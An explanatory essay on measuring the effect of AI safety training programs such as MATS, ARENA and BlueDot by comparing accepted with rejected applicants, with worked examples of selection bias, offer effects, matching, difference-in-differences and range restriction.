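# Comparing accepted and rejected applicants to measure the effect of AI safety training programs

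## Why rejected applicants are a natural comparison group

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and field-building programs recruit and train people for it. Research fellows spend some months on a project under an experienced researcher, usually with a stipend. Bootcamps teach technical skills in a few intensive weeks, courses take larger groups through the field's arguments and literature, and camps put small teams to work on a shared project. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) put the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3%, based on data she had not yet published. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026.

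The programs mostly try to help people start careers in AI safety. ARENA, a London bootcamp in machine-learning engineering, aims to find strong participants, teach them, introduce them to people already in the field, and speed up their move into it. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship with about 120 fellows per cohort, wants to train "the next generation of AI safety researchers and founders". The natural way to measure success is to count the alumni who now work in the field, and MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 do.

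Some of that 75% would have entered the field without MATS, but we can't tell how many from the percentage alone. The obvious way to estimate the number is to compare accepted applicants with rejected ones, though a September 2026 audit of 17 AI safety programs found that none had published such a comparison.

### How applicants end up on one side or the other

Admission usually involves several stages. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS asked for written answers, a short reasoning test and two references. Applicants who advance then apply to particular research streams, though those in the Empirical track first take one or two standardized assessments. Mentors read the stream applications, often interview applicants or set them a work test, and rank those they would like to work with. MATS makes offers through a matching process that uses both the mentors' and the applicants' rankings. ARENA's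 process is simpler, with an application, a coding test and an interview.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, has counts for each filter. Of 2,203 applicants, 126 received an offer. The rest stopped at quite different points:

| Where the applicant stopped | Number |
|---|---|
| Initial screen | 212 |
| Composite score computed from the application | 1,187 |
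| Mentor review, with no mentor ranking the applicant | 615 |
| Waitlist, after at least one mentor ranked the applicant | 63 |

The 2,077 "rejected applicants" range from people who missed a minimum bar to people a mentor wanted, and some may have withdrawn. Comparing the 126 with all 2,077 is much cruder than comparing them with the 63.

### The counterfactual and selection bias

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person, or to the field, without the program. Nobody can observe it for someone who took part. Every evaluation method substitutes something observable for it, and some substitutes are better than others.

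Suppose that 70% of a program's accepted applicants later work in AI safety, against 40% of those it rejected. The gap is 30 percentage points. Now suppose, as no evaluator could know directly, that 60% of the accepted group would have ended up in the field anyway. The gap then splits into two parts:

gap = program effect + selection bias

70 − 40 = (70 − 60) + (60 − 40)

30 = 10 + 20

Selection bias is the part of the difference between accepted and rejected applicants that would exist even if the program did nothing. Here it makes up two thirds of the gap. An evaluator who uses the rejected group's 40% as the counterfactual will therefore estimate an effect three times the real one. An evaluator who looks only at the alumni percentage, which assumes that none of the alumni would have entered the field otherwise, will estimate an effect seven times the real one.

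The bias probably runs in that direction, because one of ARENA's two main selection criteria is how likely the applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, which is very nearly the outcome a later evaluation would measure. When ARENA surveyed the 26 people who finished its eighth round in June 2026, six had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, and all six had received their offers before the bootcamp began. ARENA discloses this, but a follow-up a year later that only counted jobs would count all six as successes.

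The selection bias can also be negative. Suppose a program sought people who were unlikely to enter the field without help, and only 30% of those it accepted would have entered on their own. If 70% of accepted applicants and 40% of rejected applicants still entered the field, the program effect would be 40 points and the selection bias minus 10, so the raw gap of 30 points would understate the effect. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. We would need data to tell whether this outweighs the preference for people already on their way into the field, and the answer could differ between programs.

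### Why applicants beat the general public

Economists studying job training faced this problem decades earlier. *Program Applicants as a Comparison Group in Evaluating Training Programs* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 1995) reviews attempts since the 1960s to measure the effect of American government training programs. Some early studies compared participants' earnings before and after training. This overstated the programs' effect, because people tend to sign up just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low and likely to recover with or without training. Later experiments confirmed this by showing that earnings also rose sharply among applicants who had been randomly denied training.

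Other researchers compared participants with workers from national surveys who were similar in characteristics such as age, education and past income. The results varied widely depending on the statistical method. Bell and colleagues argue that the comparison group itself was the problem, because two people with the same recorded income may be in very different situations. For example, one may have been poor for years and have no interest in retraining, while the other lost a job last month and has just gone to a training office.

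Much the same argument applies to AI safety. A software engineer picked at random may match a fellow on age, degree and salary but never have heard of the field. Rejected applicants know about it, care enough to spend hours on forms and tests, and are looking for a change at the same time as those who are accepted. ARENA narrows the pool further by advertising mainly where people already know something about AI safety, such as the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Nearly any program that recruits this way would look very effective if its participants were compared with the general public, almost none of whom enter AI safety.

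Applicants still differ from one another, and Bell and colleagues group them by how they left the process. Withdrawals drop out before a decision, no-shows are offered a place but don't take it up, and screen-outs, as they call them, are turned away by staff. Withdrawals and no-shows chose to leave, for reasons an evaluator seldom learns, such as waning interest or a better offer elsewhere. Staff have to choose screen-outs using what they can observe about applicants, and an evaluator can in principle obtain the same information and adjust for it.

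How far that holds depends on the selection method. The composite score that MATS used for its Empirical track in summer 2026 gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills, so an evaluator could reproduce it exactly. But a mentor's impression from a half-hour interview may be recorded only as a position in a ranking. If the mentor noticed drive, and drive helps people get jobs, then two applicants with identical files can still have different job prospects.

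Haphazard selection helps the comparison because it makes accepted and rejected applicants more alike. Bell and colleagues quote Hardin, an evaluator of the 1960s, who took "comfort from the erratic judgment by the local employment service" that screened his applicants. Żurek complains of similar randomness in AI safety fellowships. Staff who face thousands of applications have very little time for each, and she thinks many promising people lose out for fairly random reasons. An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026) found that application features explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. But luck mostly decides between applicants of similar standing, and it does little to make the 212 who failed the initial screen resemble the 126 with offers.

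### Three ways to use them

Evaluators have three main families of design for turning rejected applicants into an estimate of the counterfactual.

A direct comparison of accepted and rejected applicants' later careers usually adjusts for recorded differences such as education or earlier research. It measures the program's effect accurately only if no unrecorded difference between the groups also affects their careers.

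A regression discontinuity design needs an admission score with a cutoff. It estimates the program's effect from the jump in outcomes at that cutoff, assuming that people just above and just below it would have had nearly the same prospects without the program.

When a program cannot take all the applicants it judged qualified at once, researchers can compare those who got a place with those who were waitlisted or lost an admission lottery. This comparison works if places were assigned by chance or by something equally unrelated to a person's prospects.

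People on an ordinary waitlist are often not chosen at random. In the summer 2026 MATS round, applicants were waitlisted because mentors had ranked them lower, so treating them as if they had lost a lottery would reintroduce selection bias.

### Offers and attendance

"Accepted" can mean that someone received an offer or that they attended, and the two groups usually differ. Take-up is the share of a group that attends. The report on ARENA's eighth round lists 30 offers in one place and 35 people selected in another. Since 27 people started, take-up was either 90% or 77%.

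Dropping accepted applicants who declined their offers can bias the comparison, even though the program never taught them anything. Someone who turns down a fellowship may have just accepted a job at an AI safety organization, so dropping that person removes a success from the accepted group. The rejected group also contains people who would have declined an offer, but evaluators can't identify them, so their successes stay in the comparison. Evaluators therefore usually begin with the offer effect, also called the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between people offered a place and people not offered one, whether or not they attended.

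The offer effect is usually smaller than the effect of attending, because people who stayed away dilute it. If an offer changes nothing for those who decline it, then

offer effect = effect of attending × (take-up with an offer − take-up without one)

where the effect of attending is an average over the people whom the offer brings in. Say attendance raises a person's chance of working in AI safety by 10 points, and nobody without an offer attends. With ARENA's 90% take-up the offer effect would be 9 points, and with 77% it would be 7.7. An evaluator who has measured the offer effect can run the sum backwards and divide by the difference in take-up. The condition deserves some suspicion in this field, though, because an offer from a selective fellowship may help on a CV even when its owner never attends.

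Some rejected applicants usually join a program later, either by reapplying or by going to another fellowship. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied in an earlier round. The outcomes of rejected applicants are therefore a better guide to what happens after one rejection, when many similar programs exist, than to what would happen if none of them existed.

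### Three different questions

People who ask whether a program "works" may be asking different questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

The usual question is whether the program changed its participants' paths. A study can estimate this only as an average over a group, not for any one person. Timing also matters, since ARENA's stated aim is to accelerate a transition that some participants would have made anyway. If a participant starts an AI safety job in March but would otherwise have started it the following January, a follow-up in June will show an effect and one two years later will show none, and both will be correct. Those ten months may have been worth paying for, but the percentage of participants "working in the field" on a single date doesn't measure that gain.

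An evaluator also has to decide which applicants' paths to estimate. The marginal applicant is the one who would lose their place if the cohort shrank slightly. Bell and colleagues point out that a regression discontinuity design gives its most trustworthy estimate for this person. For anyone well above the cutoff, the evaluator has to extend a trend seen among rejected applicants into a range where there may be none. A funder needs the marginal effect to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, and the average effect across all participants to decide whether the program should exist.

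A program's effect on applicants near the cutoff could differ greatly from its effect on the strongest participants. An organizer who believes that two or three exceptional people produce most of a cohort's value can reasonably object that near-misses are no guide to them. But exceptional people are also the most likely to have entered the field without the program, so it may have contributed little to their achievements, even if those are large. Comparisons near the cutoff cannot settle this because they leave out the strongest applicants.

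The hardest question is whether a program increases the number of people working in the field. Suppose two equally good candidates for an organization's only vacancy apply to the same fellowship. The fellowship admits one of them by lottery, and she gets the job because of it. The lottery is flawless and the measured effect is as large as possible, but the field employs one more researcher, just as it would have without the fellowship. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organizations are short of senior researchers who can supervise juniors, and that this shortage keeps promising candidates out. Where a shortage of supervisors limits the number of junior jobs, as in this example, an evaluator would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead, and whether that person would have been any worse.

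## What AI safety programs have published about their effects

An evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety posted the September 2026 audit of 17 programs on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The auditor used AI tools to find what each program had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page. The audit covered MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, SPAR, Pathfinder, the Global Challenges Project, Kairos, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research, Talos, Astra, Anthropic Fellows, MARS, ERA Cambridge and Horizon.

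| What the auditor looked for | Programs that published it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before the cohort started | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

Every program that discussed its counterfactual relied on asking its own participants. None had published anything on displacement, which is when a participant takes a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. The auditor counted at least $70 million in funding for such programs.

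The auditor argues that a comparison would be cheap because every program turns away a large majority of its applicants, scores them numerically and still has their contact details. This is probably about right for the selective fellowships, but it doesn't hold for every program. BlueDot's 2022 course made offers to three quarters of its applicants, and its 2024 course sorted applicants into five grades rather than ranking them by a number.

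Most programs publish a placement rate. LASR Labs reports in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos reports a rate of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in a donation appeal. BlueDot reports that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. Even if these figures are accurate, they don't measure how many alumni would have found such work without the program, and neither does MATS's 75%.

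For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. His preliminary estimate was that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. He had no formal definition of that work and could only include people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, which people who have left the field may be less likely to do. Of the 647, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, so two programs can count the same career as a success. Clay lists the share who would have entered the field anyway as an open question and asks for help answering it.

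### Before and after

BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, and its *2022 AI alignment course impact* is the clearest example of a before-and-after comparison. BlueDot received 450 applications for the course and made 342 offers. From the application forms and CVs, staff judged that 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety. They later searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts, surveyed alumni in January 2024, and counted 123 people working on it more or less full time. BlueDot describes this as a rise from 5% to 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

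The course can be credited with all 105 extra people only if none of them would have made the move without it. This is hard to believe, since 85 of them had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The field was also changing, and BlueDot notes that graduates now have far more opportunities than they did in 2022.

BlueDot says the course helped 85 of the 105 find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had either planned a different career or done no career planning. After comparing those plans with their later actions and survey answers, BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not otherwise be in the field, though by the end of the post it says this of all 20. BlueDot's own estimate of the people it brought into the field is therefore at most 20 out of 342, or about 6%, compared with the headline rise of 31 percentage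 points.

The choice of number matters a lot to a funder. At roughly £440 per student, 342 places cost about £150,000. That is £1,400 for each new person in the field if the course gets credit for all 105, and £7,500 if it gets credit for 20. The figure of 20 is still a judgment about what people would have done without the course. Someone with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 could easily have become interested after ChatGPT came out that November.

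The remaining 108 applicants could have served as a comparison group, but BlueDot didn't follow them. It had asked every applicant for a CV or LinkedIn profile, so including them would have meant searching online for only about a third more people. If the share of the 108 working in AI safety had risen by 20 points over the same period, it would be reasonable to suspect that about two thirds of the 31-point rise had little to do with the course. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the two groups differ and a survey sent only to alumni would find some jobs that an online search misses.

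Jamie Bernardi, who ran the 2022 course with a colleague, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because the topic already interests them, so its organizers will never know which of the participants' later steps it caused. That seems too pessimistic, since comparing participants with rejected applicants who were also interested in the topic can help organizers estimate the average effect.

### What alumni and assessors believe

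The other common approach is to ask participants what would have happened without the program. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% said they were working on alignment or control (research on making AI systems do what people intend, and on containing them if they don't), whether in a job, in an internship or independently.

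MATS helpfully published the response rate, so readers can work out how much the missing replies could matter. A 46% response rate means there were about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported doing this work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey has no data that would narrow the range.

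In the same survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This presumably covers only those with a publication to report, since just 68% had published any alignment research. Pooling the two answers makes the number hard to use, because an alumnus who saw a small chance that the paper depended on MATS counts the same as one who was nearly certain. Some respondents also said that MATS brought a publication forward, 10% by more than six months and another 14% by one to six months.

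Alumni know their own plans better than any evaluator, and some of their claims are believable. The alum who wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, would not exist without MATS was probably in a good position to judge. It is much harder for someone who found a junior research job to know whether another route would have led to a similar job six months later. Alumni may also feel grateful to a program that paid them and introduced them to most of the people they work with.

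The audit also emphasizes that 30% of alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor suspects that people this motivated would have gone into alignment research anyway, in which case MATS may be measuring whom it selects rather than how it affects them. But people also accept low pay for things they think will help them a lot. We would expect someone who thought MATS was their only way into the field to be as willing to attend for free as someone who didn't need it, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of whether participants needed the program.

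A second MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses from alumni as recent as cohort 8.1. An unsigned analysis of the survey describes the respondents as heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. The table of results puts the share working at AI safety organizations between 83% and 100% in every cohort, but the written summary gives "50–80%+". Each cohort in the table has between 4 and 20 respondents.

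That survey is more useful on how alumni think MATS helped them. The most common answer was greater research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Skills can make someone useful who wasn't before. A resume line or a reference can help an employer find the right person faster, but alumni may truthfully credit it for a job even if they only displaced another candidate.

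AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programs that commissioned an external assessment and published it in full, although it has run on just $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The assessor, Arb Research, estimated that 5% to 10% of participants came into the field because of the camp, close to the 6% that BlueDot's figures imply for its course. Arb cautioned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so even participants who became much more involved afterwards might have done so without it. An outside assessor has less reason to be generous to the program, but Arb still had no comparison group and had to judge from participants' histories what they would have done otherwise.

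### A spot check of rejected applicants

After BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course, Adam Jones of BlueDot reviewed how well the application process had worked (Jones, 2024, *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). He looked up "a few rejected applicants" and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them, because they had shown strong skills in their applications and their LinkedIn profiles now suggested they were seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already done so.

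Jones didn't look up accepted applicants in the same way, so this isn't a comparison, and he doesn't present it as one. He also doesn't say how many people he checked or how he picked them. "Seriously trying to get into" a field is a much looser outcome than having a job in it. Only a few months had passed since the course, so a difference in careers would have had little time to appear.

He wanted to find out whether BlueDot was choosing well, so a rejected applicant who does well counts as a selection mistake. But that person is also evidence that good applicants can get into AI safety without the course, which matters when estimating the course's effect. A program that only checks its selection can collect a list of such people and conclude that it should expand, when the list may be evidence that these applicants didn't need the program.

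The retrospective suggests that BlueDot could have made a proper comparison. It usually accepted applicants graded "weak yes" or "strong yes" and some of those graded "neutral", so there were both accepted and rejected applicants with a neutral grade. Grades also weren't very informative among those accepted. According to Jones, 14% of the "strong yes" participants submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% were highly engaged, compared with 30%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Facilitators did recommend "strong yes" participants more often, at 11% compared with 5%. If grades predict careers as weakly as they predict projects, the accepted and rejected neutral applicants may have been fairly similar, though staff must have had some reason for choosing between them.

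MATS has gone further in linking its records. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* matches application data to a tracker of papers and citations with 584 entries from cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. The tracker covers only fellows, so the study is about which fellows publish. Adding rejected applicants to the tracker would be a first step toward finding out whether the fellowship causes people to publish.

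### How programs replied

According to the audit, the organizations with the most money shared the fewest details. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that MATS has the most money of these programs and tries to share a lot of data. He thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, while better-funded programs had little incentive to do the same. That may explain the pattern, but it wouldn't reassure donors much, because it would mean that programs publish careful evidence only when they need money.

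Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, had made several very detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and never published them. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. The audit found no published comparisons, but someone may have run one privately. Kidd didn't say whether Coefficient Giving had looked at rejected applicants, and other programs can't learn from unpublished evaluations. One commenter added that a funder choosing between grants is doing a different job from an evaluator estimating an effect. In a retrospective on its careers grants, Coefficient Giving said that applicants vary widely in how they monitor outcomes, and that it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

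Kidd's more substantial point was that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. He said many fellows would have started such careers eventually, and he doesn't regard that as a failure. The auditor replied that this makes evaluation easier, because evaluators can observe how long both fellows and rejected applicants take to get a first AI safety job. The auditor seems right. If speed is the aim, an alumni survey in which 10% report a gain of more than six months is a poor substitute for comparing the actual dates. Kidd said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

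The most concrete response came from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and wasn't among the 17. It said the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes a survey response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to people who didn't reply, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. It had chosen its outcome measures before the alumni survey but not before the cohorts ran. It had no comparison group, but said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort.

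The auditor also proposed a study that would pool applicants across programs and compare those on either side of the admission cutoff. Nobody has yet published such a study in AI safety. However, three organizations outside the 17 programs that recruit for AI safety or neighboring causes have compared applicants who got a place with those who didn't. They are Leaf, which runs courses for teenagers; the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills; and Animal Advocacy Careers, a careers charity.

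## Direct comparisons of accepted and rejected applicants

The simplest method is to compare what accepted and rejected applicants are doing a year or two later. A program can do this without changing its admissions process, and can start with cohorts that finished long ago. The hard part is adjusting for how the two groups already differed.

### Choosing whom to compare, and on what

The evaluator first decides which rejected applicants to follow. For the summer 2026 MATS round, for example, they could follow all 2,077 or only the 63 on the waitlist. A narrower group makes the comparison fairer but smaller, and its members are the most likely to have got into another program.

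The study must then measure the same outcome in both groups, in the same way and the same length of time after the admission decision. The September 2026 audit suggested full-time work in AI safety eighteen months after the decision, with publications as a second outcome. Anyone can look up most of this on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't depend on rejected applicants answering a survey. Ideally, the person classifying the careers wouldn't know who had been accepted, though a profile that lists the fellowship would reveal this.

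The rejected applicants should also come from the same round as the fellows. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, about 60% of fellows from cohort 6.0 had a publication, compared with roughly one in seven from cohort 9.0. Cohort 6.0 had about two years to publish, while cohort 9.0 had about six months. An evaluator who compared cohort 6.0's fellows with people rejected from cohort 9.0 would find a large effect even if the fellowship had none.

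Comparing accepted and rejected applicants can be misleading if the outcome is tied to the program itself. Yale's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, ran an introductory fellowship for students. The organizers knew of only about three rejected applicants who had ever become involved in the group, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. Involvement in the group may be a poor measure of the fellowship's effect, because people have an obvious reason to avoid a club that has just rejected them, and some may have got involved in the same causes elsewhere. Papers written during a research fellowship raise a similar problem, because the program gives fellows a project and a mentor. These papers are a real product of the program, but counting them doesn't measure whether its alumni go on to do more research.

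### Adjusting for measured differences

Suppose a program accepts 100 of its 1,000 applicants, and that earlier research experience is the only other thing that affects whether they enter the field. An evaluator might find these invented results:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Had done research before | 60 people, 50% later in the field | 180 people, 40% later in the field |
| Had not | 40 people, 25% later in the field | 720 people, 15% later in the field |
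| Everyone | 100 people, 40% later in the field | 900 people, 20% later in the field |

The raw gap between accepted and rejected applicants in this example is 20 percentage points. Among applicants with the same research experience, the gap is 10 points, which is the program's effect. The other 10 points arise because accepted applicants were more likely to have already done research.

Regression makes this adjustment for several characteristics at once. The evaluator fits an equation such as

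outcome = a + b × accepted + c₁ × research experience + c₂ × education + … + error

where "accepted" is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for the rest. The number b is then the estimated effect of acceptance. It is right only if the equation describes the other characteristics well enough, and if nothing left over in the error term influences both acceptance and the outcome. A simple regression assumes, for example, that a third year of research experience helps as much as the first.

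Matching avoids some of those assumptions about the equation. The evaluator pairs each accepted applicant with one or more rejected applicants who had similar records, then averages the differences in outcome. This requires rejected applicants who resemble the accepted ones. A program that admits strictly by score won't have any with the same score, but MATS probably would. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 147 of the 791 applicants who reached the mentor stage in the Empirical track, and that the scores of ranked and unranked applicants overlapped substantially. An evaluator could therefore find pairs with equal scores, but would still have to ask why a mentor preferred one of the two.

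With either method, the evaluator should adjust only for things settled before the admission decision. Fellows may meet people during the program who later help them find jobs. Adjusting for how many researchers each person knows at follow-up would therefore remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

Motivation and professional networks are probably the most important things that application data miss. Nearly everyone who applies to an AI safety fellowship will write that they care about AI safety, so it is hard to tell from a form who would keep trying after a rejection and who would go back to their old job. Applications reveal more about networks. The MATS selection analysis found that references from people at AI safety organizations were more closely associated with selection than other kinds of reference. An evaluator could adjust for whether an applicant had such a reference,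 but not for whether they had a friend who would mention a vacancy before it was advertised. If accepted applicants are also more motivated or better connected in ways the data miss, the adjusted estimate will still be too high.

The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics made a small comparison of accepted and rejected applicants to its introductory fellowship. The group had more applicants than it could take and rejected about 60% of them. Accepted applicants were 35% more likely to engage with the group in other ways, such as going to a social or joining the committee, and the difference was statistically significant. When the organizers adjusted for interview and written scores, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.76). They concluded that the fellowship probably hadn't caused the extra engagement.

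The fellowship may have had no effect, but the adjusted result is weak evidence for that. It was adjusted for the scores the organizers had used to choose the fellows, so few accepted and rejected applicants had similar enough scores to compare. The organizers also measured engagement only while the fellowship was running. Still, anyone who saw only the unadjusted result would have credited the fellowship with a difference that its interviewers may have already spotted among the applicants.

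### Comparing changes instead of levels

When an evaluator knows how both groups were doing before the program, it is possible to compare how much each group changed:

estimated effect = (accepted after − accepted before) − (rejected after − rejected before)

A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change in rejected applicants' outcomes from the change in accepted applicants' outcomes. This removes any difference between the groups that stays constant, even one that nobody recorded. If accepted applicants had always published one more paper a year than rejected ones, that gap would cancel out. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the program.

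Comparing changes instead of levels adds little when the outcome is working in AI safety. Most applicants to an entry-level program don't yet work in the field, so both groups start at or near zero and the two comparisons give almost the same answer. Motivation is also likely to affect how much applicants change. Of two software engineers with no AI safety experience, one may be about to quit her job and look for research work while the other is just curious. The method is more useful for outcomes on which applicants already differ, such as papers or contacts in the field.

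The organizers of EAGxAustralia 2023, an effective altruism conference in Melbourne, surveyed attendees before the conference and again about six months after it, and asked the same questions of people who hadn't attended. They found this comparison group mainly through a mailing list, Facebook groups and personal invitations. They also contacted people who had been accepted but hadn't come, but they didn't use rejected applicants. In total, 38 attendees and 40 people in the comparison group completed both surveys.

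The two groups were already very different before the conference. Attendees knew an average of 12.9 people in the movement well enough to ask a favor, compared with 4.9 in the other group, and had been to 5.7 events in six months, compared with 3.1. A survey taken only after the conference would have made these differences look like benefits of attending. When the organizers compared how the two groups changed, they found no significant effect on friendships, event attendance or any other measure except donations. They thought they could rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures, though with so few people they could easily have missed smaller ones.

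The result for donations was almost certainly wrong. Attendees' donations over six months rose by 43 Australian dollars and the comparison group's fell by 1,263, so the estimated benefit of the conference was 1,306 dollars (p = 0.004). But many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June. Only the first survey's six-month window included June, and the comparison group contained more large donors, so its donations would have fallen more even without the conference. When the organizers removed three people who appeared to give once a year, the estimate fell to 341 dollars and was no longer significant.

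Rejected applicants would at least have wanted to attend. The organizers suggested that a larger conference could randomly admit half of about sixty borderline applicants.

### How large selection bias can be

If admission scores and later performance have a linear relationship with correlation r, applicants who score one standard deviation higher will perform r standard deviations better on average. Selection alone would therefore produce a gap in average performance between accepted and rejected applicants equal to r times the gap in their average scores, with both gaps measured in standard deviations.

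Now suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and the program admits the top share p of applicants. Let z be the cutoff and φ(z) the height of the normal curve at that point. The average score is φ(z)/p among accepted applicants and −φ(z)/(1 − p) among rejected ones. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by r gives

gap with no program effect = r × φ(z) / (p(1 − p))

For a program that admits 10% of applicants, the cutoff is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755. Accepted applicants score on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean and rejected ones 0.195 below it, so the gap in scores is 1.95. If r is 0.5, accepted applicants will outperform rejected ones by about 0.98 standard deviations even if the program has no effect.

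Suppose the best-performing fifth of all applicants get jobs in the field. With the same 10% admission rate and r of 0.5, about 51% of accepted applicants and 17% of rejected ones would get these jobs. An evaluator would find a gap of 34 percentage points even if the program had no effect.

Most of this bias comes from comparing people at opposite ends of the pool. An evaluator could instead compare the lower half of those admitted with the next 5% of applicants. Their average scores are 1.45 and 1.15, so the gap in performance falls to about 0.15 standard deviations. In the jobs example, the rates would be 45% and 38%. The table gives the gap for different correlations, still assuming that the program admits 10% and has no effect.

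| Correlation r | All accepted vs. all rejected | All accepted vs. next 5% | Lower half of accepted vs. next 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 1.36 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Comparing near-miss rejected applicants with everyone accepted, including the strongest, still leaves about twice as much bias as comparing them with only the lower half of the accepted group.

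The program's selectivity has surprisingly little effect on the gap between all accepted and all rejected applicants. With r at 0.5, the gap is 0.80 standard deviations if the program admits half of its applicants and 1.09 if it admits 5%. The correlation matters much more, and it must be between the score and the outcome the evaluator measures. A score might be a poor predictor of research ability but a good predictor of who gets a job, because employers read the same CVs.

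### How well admission scores predict performance

The most detailed evidence on r comes from the unsigned MATS selection analysis, published on its own website in May 2026. Whoever wrote it had detailed application records and mentor evaluations, and so presumably worked at MATS or with it. The technical notes mention a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's Claude, so an AI system may have done some of the work.

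MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses application features to predict how mentors later rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. These features explained 8% of the variance in cohort 7.0, 34% in cohort 8.0 and 26% in cohort 9.0. The square roots of those shares give correlations of roughly 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51 between the ratings and the best-fitting combination of features. The accompanying text gives the explained variance as less than 25%, which is wrong for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0.

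These correlations may be too high. The regressions for the two later cohorts used at least seven features and covered only 67 and 55 fellows. In groups of that size, seven random features would explain 11% to 13% of the variance on average. The regression weights were also fitted to the ratings, while the people who made the admission decisions had to choose their weights without seeing the ratings.

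But the data cover only people whom MATS admitted, which lowers the correlations. Admitted applicants mostly have good scores, so their scores vary too little to predict much, a problem called range restriction. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and so explains 25% of the variance. If a program admits exactly the top 10% by that score, the correlation among those admitted will be only about 0.23, and the score will explain 5% of the variance. Someone who looked only at the fellows would conclude that the score was nearly worthless, even though it was quite useful for choosing them from all the applicants.

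The summer 2026 applications show a similar pattern. MATS compared the composite scores of applicants ranked by at least one mentor with those of applicants no mentor ranked. The ranked applicant had the higher score in 82% of pairs across the whole Empirical pool of 1,683 people, and in 68% of pairs among the 791 who reached the mentor stage. Guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop comes from range restriction and part from circularity, because MATS had used the composite to decide who reached the mentors. These figures measure whether mentors wanted an applicant, and we don't yet know how well the people they chose performed.

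Range restriction complicates the "CodeSignal paradox", named after a commercial coding test that applicants took. Test scores mattered for admission but didn't predict performance in the program, and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* checks whether this pattern holds in each of three cohorts. According to the overall MATS analysis, it does. The correlation between test scores and mentor ratings is about zero, and the unnamed author recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be good advice, but a correlation near zero among fellows doesn't establish that the test is useless among applicants. If MATS admitted weak coders only when they were impressive in some other way, those fellows would be unusually strong in other respects, which could hide a real benefit of coding skill.

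Application data was somewhat better at predicting publications. MATS built a model for each of four cohorts, and the models gave a fellow who published a higher score than one who didn't 72% to 78% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because MATS tested each model on the same fellows it used to build it. The uncertainty range for cohort 6.0 is also wide, from 54% to 88%. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the best single predictor was the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record. People who have published tend to publish again, so an evaluator who counts papers should at least adjust for earlier ones.

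An anonymous senior AI safety researcher has provided some evidence from outside any program. The researcher listed 60 junior people who were already motivated by AI safety when they first met, and rated how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. The average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

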